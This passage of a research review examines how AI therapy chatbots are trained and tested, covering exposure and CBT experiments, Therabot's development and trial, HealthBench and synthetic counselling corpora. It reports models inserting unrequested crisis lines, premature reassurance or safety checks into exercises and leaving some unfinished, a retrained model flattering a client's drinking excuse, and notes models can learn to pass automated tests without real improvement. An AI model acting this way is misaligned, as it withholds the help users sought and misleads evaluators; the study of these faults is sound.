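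Ordinary users are harder to interview than actors who have studied a case. Bean and colleagues at Oxford (2025) gave 1,298 people medical scenarios. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the whole scenario, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35%. Users often left out important details that a doctor taking a history would have asked for.

Tests of legal models mostly cover exams, research and drafting. Steenhuis and Westermann (2024) came closer to a client interview when they tested eight models on intake for a legal aid programme. The best model scored 0.82 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed and mistaken cases. But the test was about who qualified for help and did not compare the models' questions with a lawyer's, so it gives little evidence of whether a model would have asked the fire chief for his two dates.

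### Conduct over weeks and months

Studies that follow people for longer tend to measure symptoms rather than what the chatbot did. BN and colleagues cite a review of 18 trials with 3,477 participants, in which chatbots slightly reduced depression and anxiety. The benefit was largest at about eight weeks, and there was no substantial effect three months later. BN and colleagues also cite a randomised trial with 210 participants in which Therabot, a therapy chatbot, reduced symptoms. These trials can show whether a chatbot helps, but a chatbot could improve someone's mood without ever detecting that they avoid the same subject every week.

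A model's behaviour can worsen even within one conversation. In a Japanese medical test cited by BN and colleagues, the median safety score of 27 models fell from 9.5 to 5.0 as users kept pressing them for harmful answers. The test didn't compare the models with humans, and its users were trying to trick the models, which most clients don't do with a therapist.

### The case against safety training

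BN and colleagues argue that safety training teaches models to protect people from distress, even though some treatments require the client to face it. This is the leading alternative to missing data as an explanation for why models differ from trained professionals.

The main example is prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress. The client describes the traumatic event as if it were happening now and stays with the memory until it becomes more bearable. The therapist says little and regularly asks the client to rate their distress. Comforting the client, or turning their attention back to the room, can reinforce the habit of avoiding the memory.

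BN and colleagues took 250 moments from a synthetic dataset of such sessions and had four models write the therapist's reply. Three larger models judged each reply on six points, including whether it acknowledged the client's distress, whether it was therapeutically appropriate and whether it suited the current phase of treatment. GPT-5.4 had sorted the moments by severity. Acknowledgement stayed close to perfect for three of the four models, but appropriateness fell:

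| Appropriateness (0 to 1) | Routine (12 cases) | Distress (57) | Near crisis (175) | Imminent risk (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

In one case, a client relived a car crash, with horns blaring and headlights coming towards them. The reference answer only asked the client to rate their distress. Gemini told the client to notice their feet on the floor, said they were safe and mentioned emergency services. When another client remembered being held hostage and hearing sirens, Gemini advised them to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene.

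The judges flagged this kind of premature calming more than 130 times each for Qwen, Gemini and GPT-OSS. They also flagged 274 cases in which a model brought crisis lines or emergency services into an exercise, only 2 of them from Sonnet. Sonnet, Qwen and Gemini used the phrase "you are safe" in 34% to 42% of their replies.

BN and colleagues then tested the models on CBT exercises, in which the model challenges a client's unhelpful thought and suggests a more balanced one. All four models did well on 146 ordinary exercises, with overall scores of 0.93 to 0.96. In 29 more exercises, the researchers added a line about distress, such as thoughts of self-harm, to a harmless problem like housework. Scores for Qwen and Gemini hardly changed. Sonnet usually finished the exercise but added a safety check, and its score fell to 0.84. GPT-OSS left some exercises unfinished, and its score fell to 0.74.

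These results show that models can sound warm while doing the wrong thing. They are much weaker evidence that safety training is the reason, because BN and colleagues did not compare any model before and after that training. A model trained on thousands of emergency posts but almost no exposure sessions might make the same mistake about the hostage even without safety training. The GPT-OSS results also fit the safety-training explanation poorly, because the model scored worst even though only 1.6% of its replies included "you are safe".

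The CBT results don't match the exposure results as well as BN and colleagues claim. The researchers report the same ranking of models in both treatments, but Qwen and Gemini, which did badly in exposure, were the most robust in CBT. Sonnet, the best in exposure, added the most safety checks in CBT. The prompt may explain some of this, because in the CBT exercises it included an instruction to leave out crisis resources unless the danger was imminent. The judges found no safety insertions from Qwen or Gemini in those exercises.

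It is also debatable whether Sonnet's safety check was a fault. The therapists in Scholich and colleagues' study said they would drop their usual style and assess the risk if a client talked about suicide. Many supervisors would worry if a therapist heard about thoughts of self-harm and went on discussing housework.

The measurements also have problems. No clinician checked the judges, and for exposure therapy even the reference replies came from a model. The judges' ratings of appropriateness often differed, with averages of 0.52 from Opus 4.6 and 0.90 from GPT-5.4. The steepest drop is based on six cases, and the paper reports Sonnet's score for them as 0.72 in one place and 0.33 in another.

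### Which cause fits which gap

There is better evidence that later training can damage a model's counselling, though it comes from much smaller models. In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) studied replies to clients who argue against changing a habit. In motivational interviewing, a good counsellor respects the client's view and keeps working towards the goal, without arguing or giving in.

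They used direct preference optimisation, a common form of later training that shows a model pairs of replies and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. For each pair, training reduces

loss = −log σ( β [ log( p(better) / p₀(better) ) − log( p(worse) / p₀(worse) ) ] )

Here p is the probability the model gives a reply, p₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original.

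A version of Qwen3-8B retrained with argumentative replies as the worse examples became more respectful but kept to the goal less well. A judge model preferred it to the original on respect in 61% of comparisons, but on keeping to the goal in only 40%, where 50% would mean no change. When one client said he drank five or six beers but spread them over a whole evening, the original model replied that this could still be binge drinking and asked how he felt about it, while the retrained model told him that was a good point.

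Two other models also lost persistence, and Qwen3-8B lost more of it when the researchers lowered β. The pretraining data was the same throughout, so later training must have caused the loss. Telling the original model to respect the client's view, without any training, raised its respect score to 81% with no clear loss of persistence. The main weakness is the measurement of persistence, since three human coders barely agreed about it.

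After ordinary post-training but before the experiment, the models argued with the client in 24% to 60% of replies and gave in less than 9% of the time. These results do not support the simple explanation that training makes models too agreeable. Training the models to imitate good replies left respect about the same and reduced persistence.

Later training can also affect how often models ask questions. Shaikh and colleagues found that preference training made the small models they studied check their understanding and ask follow-up questions less often, which is consistent with how chatbots behaved in 2024. The prompt also matters, since Jha and colleagues' models, which were told to use motivational interviewing, gave far more reflections than questions.

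A model may also have the relevant knowledge but not use it with everyone. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) gave 41 models the same 19 cases, worded as if a clinician, a relative or the patient were asking. Many models answered clinicians as colleagues and gave the others simpler, more hedged advice. Later training could cause this difference, but so could pretraining, because doctors also write differently for patients. The study has no human answers for comparison.

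The format of a test can create differences between models and professionals. The clinicians in Baldo and colleagues' transcripts and the psychiatrist in Bengaluru spoke, while the models wrote. This probably explains much of the difference in length and some of the difference in conversational moves, since a therapist can nod to show understanding but a model has to write a sentence.

| Gap | State in the 2026 tests | Likeliest cause | Could missing sessions contribute? |
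|---|---|---|---|
| Too few questions before advice | Reversed | Later training | Probably little |
| Too many questions | Open; tools reduce it | Later training and prompt | Probably little |
| Rarely starting an exercise | Open, even with tools | Unclear | Yes |
| Problem-solving too soon after a rupture | Open, but without a human score | Later training or the test's one-strategy rule | Yes |
| Calming a client during exposure | Varies by model | Safety training or missing sessions | Yes |
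| Ending the session when a client mentions self-harm | Mostly gone | Safety training or prompt | Unlikely |
| Weak assessment of suicide risk | No direct comparison with therapists | Unclear | Yes, since such talks are rarely public |
| Missing tone and silence | Open | Text format | Only if the sessions include audio |
| Losing track of a client over months | Hardly tested | Unknown | Yes |

The lack of therapy sessions in training data most plausibly explains models' faults in tasks where a therapist has to decide when to do something, such as starting an exercise or leaving a distressed client alone with a memory. This explanation is still unproven, and later training on single replies could produce the same faults.

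### An experiment that would separate the causes

To isolate the effect of the missing sessions, a developer would start with two copies of a base model (one that has had only pretraining). The developer would continue pretraining one copy on real therapy sessions and the other on the same amount of textbooks and acted sessions, so that any difference came from the sessions being real and not from extra training on therapy material. Both copies would then get the same later training, and the developer would test each copy before and after that training.

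| | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and acted sessions | *a* | *b* |
| Real sessions | *c* | *d* |

If each letter is a score for how well the model chooses the next step, *c* − *a* measures how much the model gains from real sessions, and *d* − *b* measures how much of that gain remains after later training. If the problem is missing sessions, *a* should be low and *c* clearly higher. If later training does harm, *a* should be good, but *b* and *d* should be worse.

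A base model doesn't hold a conversation reliably, so the test would give it the first part of a session and have it write the therapist's next turn, as Baldo and colleagues did with finished chatbots. The clients and therapists in the test should not appear in the training data. Clinicians would judge the model's replies alongside replies from real therapists, without knowing the source of each. Training runs with the same setup can differ by chance, so they would need to be repeated with different random seeds, as Chen and colleagues did with three seeds for their main training runs.

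Training on real sessions might also make a model worse. Early versions of Therabot did badly after training on therapy transcripts, and a typical session contains many turns of "mm-hm" that mean little without the therapist's facial expression. The developer would need to score particular decisions, such as whether to start an exercise, as well as how closely the model's wording resembles a therapist's.

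Talkspace or another company with its own archive could run this test on an open model at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining one from scratch. The result might overstate the benefit of including sessions in an ordinary corpus, because text added at the end of pretraining can influence a model more than the same text scattered among trillions of other tokens.

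## Models trained on examples written by clinicians

A developer who cannot get records of real therapy sessions can ask experts to write conversations instead. Privacy law puts few limits on these conversations because the clients are invented. The best-documented attempt is Therabot, a therapy chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College began building in 2019 under Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist, and Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist. The team started writing its own dialogues only after chatbots trained on forum posts or therapy training videos had performed badly.

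### Three sources of training data

In *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), an episode of the podcast *What's Your Problem?*, Jacobson said that the first version learned from hundreds of thousands of conversations on peer-support forums. The team chose these conversations because research on cancer survivors and others had found that such forums improve people's mental health. But when the researchers typed that they felt depressed and asked what to do, the model replied that it could hardly get out of bed and wanted its life to be over. It had learned to answer like another member of the forum. Such a reply may comfort someone if it comes from a fellow sufferer, but it is dangerous from a program meant to treat them.

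For the second version, the team used thousands of videos made to teach psychotherapists. Some showed real patients who had consented, and others actors. This model answered the same message with "mm-hmm" and then "go on". Within about five turns, it often traced the user's problems to their parents, whom the user had not mentioned. The team's clinicians found about one reply in ten acceptable, meaning personal, clinically appropriate and responsive to the conversation.

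Press accounts describe this second dataset differently. The Daily Beast's *The Strange, Nervous Rise of the Therapist Chatbot*, published before the trial, says the model was trained on "psychotherapy transcripts". *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, specifies transcripts of educational therapy footage, which fits both descriptions. The second Therabot was therefore trained on the kind of material in AnnoMI and HOPE, the two corpora of counselling videos, and probably not on ordinary confidential sessions.

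The team then wrote its own dataset. They read the manuals of treatments that had worked in randomised trials, chapter by chapter, and picked out the techniques that would suit a text chat. For each technique, they invented a patient with a problem and a personality, and wrote both the patient's messages and the ideal replies. A second team member reviewed every dialogue before it went into the training data. About six months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a model trained on this data, tiny by today's standards, gave acceptable replies about nine times in ten.

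Not all of the writers were clinicians. Jacobson told *What's Your Problem?* that they included postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and undergraduates. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that the team that developed the dialogues included a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist.

The written dialogues also deliberately departed from ordinary therapy. A psychologist may interview a new patient for hours before starting treatment, but Jacobson told another podcast, Depresh Mode, that users found it unacceptable to answer so many questions and get nothing back. Therabot therefore starts working on a problem early. The team also wrote examples of how to continue a conversation when someone is suicidal, because a person willing to talk to the app might not be willing to call anyone. An archive of real sessions would have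 contained few examples of either approach, since both respond to how people use an app.

The team spent most of the next two years on safety. They tried to provoke harmful replies, and whenever they succeeded, they wrote new examples to correct the fault. For instance, most models will help a user lose weight, which could be disastrous for someone with an eating disorder who is already underweight.

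### What the comparison implies

Therabot's second version is evidence that the simplest remedy, training a model on therapy sessions, is not enough to make it work like a therapist. Jacobson attributes this to the mismatch between speech and text, since an "mm-hmm" that works in person is useless in a text chat.

That problem may be specific to spoken sessions. Talkspace's typed messages would contain far fewer turns of this kind. A developer could also delete the filler from spoken transcripts before training. The team has not reported trying this, so it is unclear how much of the second version's failure came from the therapists' conduct and how much from how the sessions were transcribed.

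It is equally hard to tell how much of the later success came from the written dialogues. Language models improved greatly between 2019 and 2022, and the clinical trial used models released in 2023. Jacobson told Hepburn, in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, that these were Falcon and Llama 2, two open models that the team had fine-tuned. He said that Therabot behaves similarly when the team changes the underlying model and keeps the data, and that newer models mainly add intellectual capacity. This suggests that the dialogues shape Therabot's behaviour, but it is the developer's own observation, not the result of a controlled test.

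The ratings have a similar weakness, because the people who judged nine in ten replies acceptable belonged to the team that had defined an acceptable reply. A fairer comparison would be to fine-tune separate copies of one base model on equal amounts of forum posts, cleaned session transcripts and written dialogues, and have outside clinicians rate the replies blind.

### The 2025 trial

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) reports the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. The researchers used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to recruit 210 American adults who had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use the chatbot, Therabot, and 104 to a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users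 every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four weeks.

The table shows the average change in symptom scores. Each condition has its own scale, so readers can't compare the size of changes across rows.

| Condition | Therabot, 4 weeks | Waiting list, 4 weeks | Therabot, 8 weeks | Waiting list, 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | −6.13 | −2.63 | −7.93 | −4.22 |
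| Generalised anxiety | −2.32 | −0.13 | −3.18 | −1.11 |
| Risk of an eating disorder | −9.83 | −1.66 | −10.23 | −3.70 |

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reported these results as reductions of 51% in depression, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. The percentages describe only the Therabot group. Depression also fell among people on the waiting list, and over eight weeks their improvement was more than half as large as the Therabot group's. People often sign up for a study when they feel particularly bad, so some would have improved anyway. Those on the waiting list were also free to seek treatment elsewhere.

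Users spent about six hours with Therabot and sent 260 messages on average. They rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist. People treated the software almost like a friend, which Jacobson had not expected, and some told it they loved it. The team had trained Therabot to ask what made them feel that way and not to say it back.

Staff read every message during the trial. The Star's article says they approved Therabot's replies before users saw them, but Jacobson describes reading them afterwards, usually within an hour. The main surprise was that a significant number of users asked for medical advice. Some described symptoms of a sexually transmitted disease in detail, and Therabot suggested what the disease was and how to treat it. Jacobson thought the advice was fairly reasonable but did not want a therapy chatbot to give it, so the team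 contacted these users and told them to see a doctor. Staff also followed up with users in crisis, although Jacobson said Therabot had responded to them appropriately.

The trial therefore tested Therabot together with a team that closely monitored it. When the results came out, Heinz said that no generative AI was ready to work fully on its own in mental health.

### Why the trial cannot credit the dialogues

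The trial compared people who had Therabot with people on a waiting list, so the difference between the groups reflects the written dialogues together with everything else that came with the app, including the base model's existing abilities, the daily reminder, the expectation of getting better and the occasional call from a researcher. John Torous, a psychiatrist who was not involved in the trial, told the New York Times that ChatGPT, or even a game of Tetris, might have had a similar effect.

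Researchers would have to give the control group the same app and base model, with a good prompt instead of fine-tuning, to measure what the dialogues added. Jacobson expects a prompted model to do worse. He told Depresh Mode that when someone tells a general model to act as a therapist, it also draws on fiction, including stories in which therapists have affairs with their clients. His explanation is plausible for the models of 2019, but developers have since worked hard on how general models answer people in distress.

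It is feasible to run a trial that compares two versions of the same chatbot. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes a trial of the chatbot Woebot in which 81 people used a version with generative AI and 79 used a version that followed fixed rules. The researchers chose that control group to isolate the effect of generative AI. A trial comparing versions of Therabot that differ only in their training data would isolate the effect of that data.

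### Later trials

The most informative later trial involved no clinician-written training data. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to ChatMind, a therapy chatbot, to ordinary ChatGPT, or to neither. ChatMind's developers had used prompts and extra software to make a general model lead users towards small, practical solutions. After three weeks, depression had fallen more in both chatbot groups than in the group without one, by 0.47 standard deviations with ChatMind and 0.44 with ChatGPT. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any measure.

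This strengthens Torous's objection. If ordinary ChatGPT can beat no treatment, then beating a waiting list is not evidence that a chatbot needs special training data. However, the pilot trial was too small to rule out a modest advantage for either chatbot. Only 39% of the ChatMind group finished all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. Neither chatbot significantly reduced anxiety. The participants were also not in psychiatric treatment, so the results may not apply to people as unwell as Therabot's users.

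Limbic, a British company, tested a system that adds a specialised "cognitive layer" to a language model. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026), 227 people with symptoms of depression or anxiety each had one text session, and Limbic's system delivered cognitive behavioural therapy better than unaided models and licensed therapists did. The trial was right to include unaided models, because this separates the layer's contribution from the underlying model's. But adding a layer is different from training on examples written by clinicians, and a good score for one session does not mean that the client recovered.

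Comparisons of AI with human care need a strong human benchmark. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that, in a trial with university students, those who used an AI platform had less anxiety after 12 weeks than those in face-to-face group therapy. But PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* reports that the group therapy did no better than the waiting list on anxiety, so the AI outperformed a treatment that was not working for anxiety.

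Participants' expectations may affect the results of these trials less than sceptics suppose. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) describes an online course for social anxiety in which either an AI or a human therapist gave participants feedback. Participants expected to improve more with the human, but their anxiety fell almost as much with the AI. The course itself may account for most of the improvement in both groups.

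Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (July 2026) said that several further Therabot trials were finishing or about to start. One of them, a study of people with cannabis use disorder, plans to enrol about 15 participants and has no control group, so it cannot isolate the effect of the dialogues either. A broader review, described in Yesil's *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (2026), found a modest reduction in depression across trials of generative AI, but the quality of the trials was too poor to establish whether the technology itself was responsible.

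### Clinicians as judges

Clinicians can also improve a model by judging its replies. They can rate or compare them, as raters do in RLHF, or write a rubric, which lists what a good reply should include or avoid.

The largest public example in medicine is HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes it as 5,000 health conversations with rubrics by 262 physicians who had worked in 60 countries. The model under test writes the next reply in each conversation. A second model then checks the reply against the rubric, in which each item carries positive or negative points:

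score = points earned / all the positive points available

Suppose a parent asks what to give a feverish baby. A rubric might award 8 points for asking the baby's age and 4 for listing danger signs, and deduct 6 for recommending a dose without knowing the age. A reply that only asked the age would score 8/12, or 0.67. One that listed the danger signs and recommended a dose would score (4 − 6)/12, or −0.17, even though it contained more information.

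A rubric can therefore reward a model for asking before advising, as a doctor would, even if the model has never seen a transcript of a consultation. The models of early 2025 still needed to learn this habit. They were unreliable at seeking missing information and in emergencies. The best average score had doubled within a year, but performance in the worst cases was about a third lower.

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) showed in *Rubrics as Rewards* that rubrics also work in training. A small model rewarded for satisfying rubrics on medical questions did better on HealthBench than a version rewarded with a judge model's overall ratings. A language model wrote those rubrics using reference answers, so clinicians may not need to write every rubric item themselves. TherapyGym, a training system for therapy chatbots, also uses automated rewards.

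In HealthBench, Arora and colleagues also asked physicians to write their own replies, which scored lower than the models' replies. Physicians who were given replies from September 2024 models could improve them, but they could not improve replies from April 2025 models. The rubrics may undervalue the physicians' work, because longer replies have more chances to earn points and doctors rarely write long replies to patients. But if the rubrics are roughly right, then in 2025 ordinary medical demonstrations by doctors stopped being an obvious way to improve the best models.

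HealthBench grades one reply at a time, and a language model generated most of its conversations from physicians' instructions. It cannot test whether a doctor's fourth question made good use of the answers to the first three. Scale AI's PRBench (2025) applies expert rubrics to legal and financial problems, but it mostly tests the advice rather than the interview a lawyer would hold first.

### OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations

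Over several months, more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped OpenAI change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025). Some wrote ideal responses, while others rated the model's answers or advised on the company's guidelines, which describe good and bad behaviour in each kind of conversation. OpenAI then trained the model to follow the guidelines.

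Psychiatrists and psychologists later compared more than 1,800 replies from the new GPT-5 and older models. The company also ran automated tests on deliberately difficult conversations.

| Subject | Clinicians: fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o | Replies in that review | Automated tests: compliance before and after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 677 | 27% to 92% |
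| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 630 | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 507 | 50% to 97% |

The automated tests showed a much larger improvement than the clinicians' judgments did. Compliance in the tests rose from 27% to 92%, which cut the share of failing replies by 89%, from 73% to 8%, while clinicians saw a reduction of 39%. The baselines differ, since clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and the tests compared it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. But the tests also apply the guidelines that OpenAI had trained the model to follow, and a model can learn to satisfy such tests in ways that would not impress a clinician.

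OpenAI does not report the effect of the written responses separately from that of the ratings, so it is unclear from its results whether clinicians' time is better spent writing or rating responses. The results do show that a developer can change how a model responds in emergencies within months, without access to confidential sessions.

OpenAI's later work focused more on longer conversations. *Update on mental health related work* describes tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, and OpenAI says in another update that ChatGPT has become better at recognising a risk that emerges gradually. Judging single replies can miss this kind of risk, because several messages that are harmless separately can together suggest that someone is planning suicide.

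### Writing compared with judging

Writing examples takes far more time than rating replies. Jacobson says that more than 100 people have spent over 100,000 hours on Therabot, about 50 years of full-time work, though that total covers the whole project, not just the writing. If a clinician needed ten minutes to judge a reply, judging all 1,800 in OpenAI's review once would take 300 hours. But written dialogues stay useful longer, because the Dartmouth team could reuse its dataset whenever a better base model appeared, while a rating of one model's reply is little help in judging the next model. Rubrics are reusable too, and an automatic grader can apply them to any number of replies.

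Written examples and judges' ratings have different gaps. Writers cover only the situations they think of, and nobody on the Therabot team had expected users to ask about sexually transmitted diseases. Judges see how a model responds to such a message, but a developer can only reward behaviour that the model sometimes produces. The models that Baldo and colleagues tested almost never started a therapeutic exercise, so judges would have had very few examples to reward. A hundred written dialogues in which the therapist suggests slow breathing at the right moment could teach a model to start such exercises, and ratings could then refine the behaviour.

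Money also affects which situations are covered. OpenAI concentrated on emergencies and emotional reliance, and estimated that each type affects between 0.07% and 0.15% of users in a given week. This focus is sensible for a company worried about deaths, but it provides little guidance for the ordinary middle of a treatment, when a client is bored with the exercises or annoyed with the therapist.

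Judging has the advantage of exposing disagreement. OpenAI's experts agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and a common correction, Cohen's kappa, removes it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For an observed agreement of 74%, kappa depends on how often the experts approve replies. If every expert approved half of the replies, two of them would agree by chance 50% of the time, and kappa would be 0.48. If every expert approved 80%, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa only 0.19. OpenAI does not give the approval rates, so its figures could reflect anything from moderate agreement to very little.

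Examples written by experts hide disagreements between therapists. One person writes a reply, a colleague approves it, and the model learns it as the correct answer, although a therapist from another school of therapy might have done the opposite. This gives Therabot a consistent manner, which probably helps its users, but it also makes the team's preferences hard to distinguish from good practice. When experts rate replies instead, a reply that most of them accept may be one that none of them would have chosen.

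Experts who write dialogues also tend to describe how sessions should go. The Therabot team took its techniques from treatment manuals and invented the patients, and Jacobson agreed with an interviewer that the work was a lot like writing a screenplay. Because each dialogue is written to demonstrate an exercise, the invented patient is likely to understand it and find it at least somewhat useful, whereas real patients may forget their homework, change the subject, or agree politely and do nothing.

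Some idealisation of the therapist's side is desirable, because a chatbot shouldn't copy an average therapist on a bad day. More is lost by idealising the patient's side and the moments when a therapist must recover from a mistake. A writing team could include such moments on purpose, but it would have to guess how a hurt or bored patient behaves. Clinicians who rate replies to real users can at least read the real messages that came before each reply.

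In Therabot's trial, 106 real patients sent the chatbot roughly 27,500 messages, and the researchers measured their symptoms before, during and after the trial. But Heinz told Valley News (2026) that the team has never trained on these conversations, because every participant would have to consent and someone could probably identify participants even with their names removed.

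## Comparisons of simulated and human conversations

A language model running on four graphics processors can write more than twice as many messages in five days as Therabot's users sent during the trial. Many researchers now use such text, called synthetic dialogue, in place of counselling transcripts. It ends the shortage of text, but it helps only if models can learn from it what they would have learned from the missing sessions. That depends largely on process fidelity, which is how closely a simulated conversation matches human ones turn by turn, not only in how it ends.

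### How models write a session

In the simplest method, one model writes both sides of the conversation as a script. CACTUS, a corpus of about 31,600 CBT sessions in English, started from personas and negative thoughts written by crowdworkers. As Gong and colleagues describe it, GPT-3.5 turned each thought into an intake form, chose three techniques and planned how to reach a more balanced thought, which the source data already supplied. GPT-4o then wrote the whole conversation in one pass, so it had the ending before writing the client's first line. The developers also tried using two models, but human evaluators found the single-model scripts more natural.

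Simulated conversations can use two models, one playing the client and the other the counsellor. For SimPsyDial, a Chinese corpus of 1,000 sessions, researchers gave the client model a real forum post as a backstory and told it to reveal its problems step by step. But when Gong and colleagues generated conversations this way, the models often continued past the natural stopping point until the software cut them off. The client model also sometimes took on the counsellor's role.

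Real questionnaires can give the client a more exact history. *Roleplaying with Structure* (Vu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used anonymised data from a German research project on 2,090 people with and without major depression. Its method, SQPsych, converts each person's age, family background and scores on depression scales into plain English, which two models use to act out a session. The terms of access did not allow the researchers to send the data to a company such as OpenAI, so they ran seven open models on their own machines. They released the conversations but not the questionnaires, relying on the earlier anonymisation rather than differential privacy.

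SQPsych gives the client's questionnaire answers to both the client model and the therapist model, so the therapist has less reason to ask about them. Wang and colleagues avoided this in their study of how much personal information users reveal. They gave the user's profile, which came from a US health survey, only to the model playing the user.

Other developers start from a case plan. PsychEval used GPT-5 to turn 369 published Chinese case reports into courses of six to ten sessions. Its prompts require the client to show some resistance and to change the subject once or twice. *PSY-STEP* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) planned the individual steps within a session. Each client has a surface problem, such as dreading meetings, and an underlying automatic thought, such as "everyone thinks I'm stupid". One stage of the session draws out the thought, and the next follows five to seven steps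 to change it.

Lee and colleagues discarded about a third of their dialogues for poor technique or skipped steps. Three mental health professionals then rated 130 of the rest on six criteria, and the average scores ranged from 4.83 to 4.96 out of 5. Several of the criteria measured how well the dialogue drew out the thought and followed its plan, so a realistic session where the client derailed the plan would have scored badly.

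PsyDial, with its real counsellors and rewritten clients, is useful for finding out which side of a synthetic conversation goes wrong.

### Distress scored turn by turn

*Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong et al., November 2026) compared ten corpora. Three have human counsellors: paid peer supporters in ESConv, demonstrators in AnnoMI and professionals in PsyDial. Four are existing synthetic corpora, CACTUS, PsychEval, SimPsyDial and PsyChain, the last of which was written by a chain of cooperating models. The researchers generated the other three themselves, 2,050 conversations in total, using prompts modelled on a crisis text line.

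OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave each message one of 38 emotion labels, and a fixed scheme converted the client's emotions into distress scores from 0 to 1. Two other models produced similar scores for a sample of ESConv, but this doesn't show that people would see the same emotions in the messages.

Many synthetic clients end in a plausible emotional state. In CACTUS, 78.2% of clients end on a positive note, and in PsyChain 88.2% do, compared with 67.3% in ESConv's human conversations. But in the researchers' earliest conversations between two models, 57% of clients never switched between negative and positive.

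Gong and colleagues then measured how well a counsellor's turn predicts the client's next state. They used conditional mutual information, the extra information, in bits, that one variable gives about another when a third is already known. Here *X* is the client's current distress (low, medium or high), *Z* is what the counsellor does, and *Y* is the client's distress in the next message:

I(*Z*; *Y* | *X*) = Σ p(*x*, *z*, *y*) log₂ [ p(*y* | *x*, *z*) / p(*y* | *x*) ]

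Suppose that every client is highly distressed, and that the counsellor reassures half of them and asks the other half a question. If distress falls in 50% of cases either way, the counsellor's choice predicts nothing and the result is 0 bits. If it falls after 60% of reassurances and 40% of questions, the result is

0.6 × log₂(0.6 / 0.5) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.5) ≈ 0.029 bits

If reassurance always worked and questions never did, it would be 1 bit.

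Small samples produce some apparent information by chance. To correct for this, the researchers shuffle the counsellors' turns among moments when clients were equally distressed, recalculate, and subtract the average result. They shuffle turns only within the same fifth of the conversation, which removes the effect of both speakers changing as the conversation progresses. For example, if a script makes the counsellor warmer and the client happier towards the end, warm remarks will come before happy replies even if the client ignores everything the counsellor says.

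The researchers call the result coupling. They calculate it separately for the counsellor's strategy, such as a question or a suggestion, and the counsellor's emotion. The last column below shows the combined frequency of the two most common strategies in each corpus, excluding the category "others".

| Corpus | Clients who end positive | Strategy coupling (bits) | Emotional coupling (bits) | Two commonest strategies |
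|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | 67.3% | 0.039 | 0.019 | 43.8% |
| AnnoMI | 27.7% | 0.012 | 0.011 | 37.8% |
| PsyDial (regenerated clients) | 56.9% | 0.027 | 0.020 | 52.5% |
| CACTUS | 78.2% | 0.040 | 0.009 | 58.7% |
| PsychEval | 48.0% | 0.034 | 0.008 | 94.0% |
| SimPsyDial | 84.2% | 0.016 | 0.004 | 66.6% |
| PsyChain | 88.2% | 0.004 | 0.007 | 71.2% |
| Gong and colleagues, one model | 60.8% | 0.014 | 0.007 | 68.0% |
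| Gong and colleagues, two models | 19.5% | 0.004 | 0.002 | 85.7% |

Coupling is weak even between people. In the example, ESConv's 0.019 bits would result if distress fell after 58% of one kind of remark and 42% of the other. Every synthetic corpus falls clearly below that figure. However, CACTUS and PsychEval match ESConv on strategy, which Gong and colleagues attribute to a single model writing both speakers' lines to one plan.

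The researchers conclude that synthetic conversations lack the responsiveness of human ones, but their table gives reasons for caution. AnnoMI's conversations are between people, yet it has lower strategy coupling than three of the published synthetic corpora and barely higher emotional coupling than CACTUS. PsyDial matches ESConv on emotional coupling even though GPT-4o wrote the clients' messages, probably because GPT-4o had access to the counsellor's later messages. Coupling alone therefore doesn't prove whether a machine wrote a conversation or whether anyone was responding.

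Conversations between two separate models have some of the weakest coupling, partly because in 78% of them the client stays highly distressed throughout. If distress hardly ever changes, nothing the counsellor does can predict a change.

The finding that synthetic counsellors show a narrower range of behaviour is better supported, because it holds against all three corpora with human counsellors. The two most common strategies make up 38% to 53% of the human counsellors' turns and 59% to 94% of the synthetic ones. Self-disclosure is a weaker example because its share of turns, at most 2.5% in any synthetic set, is far below ESConv's 11.9% but close to professional practice.

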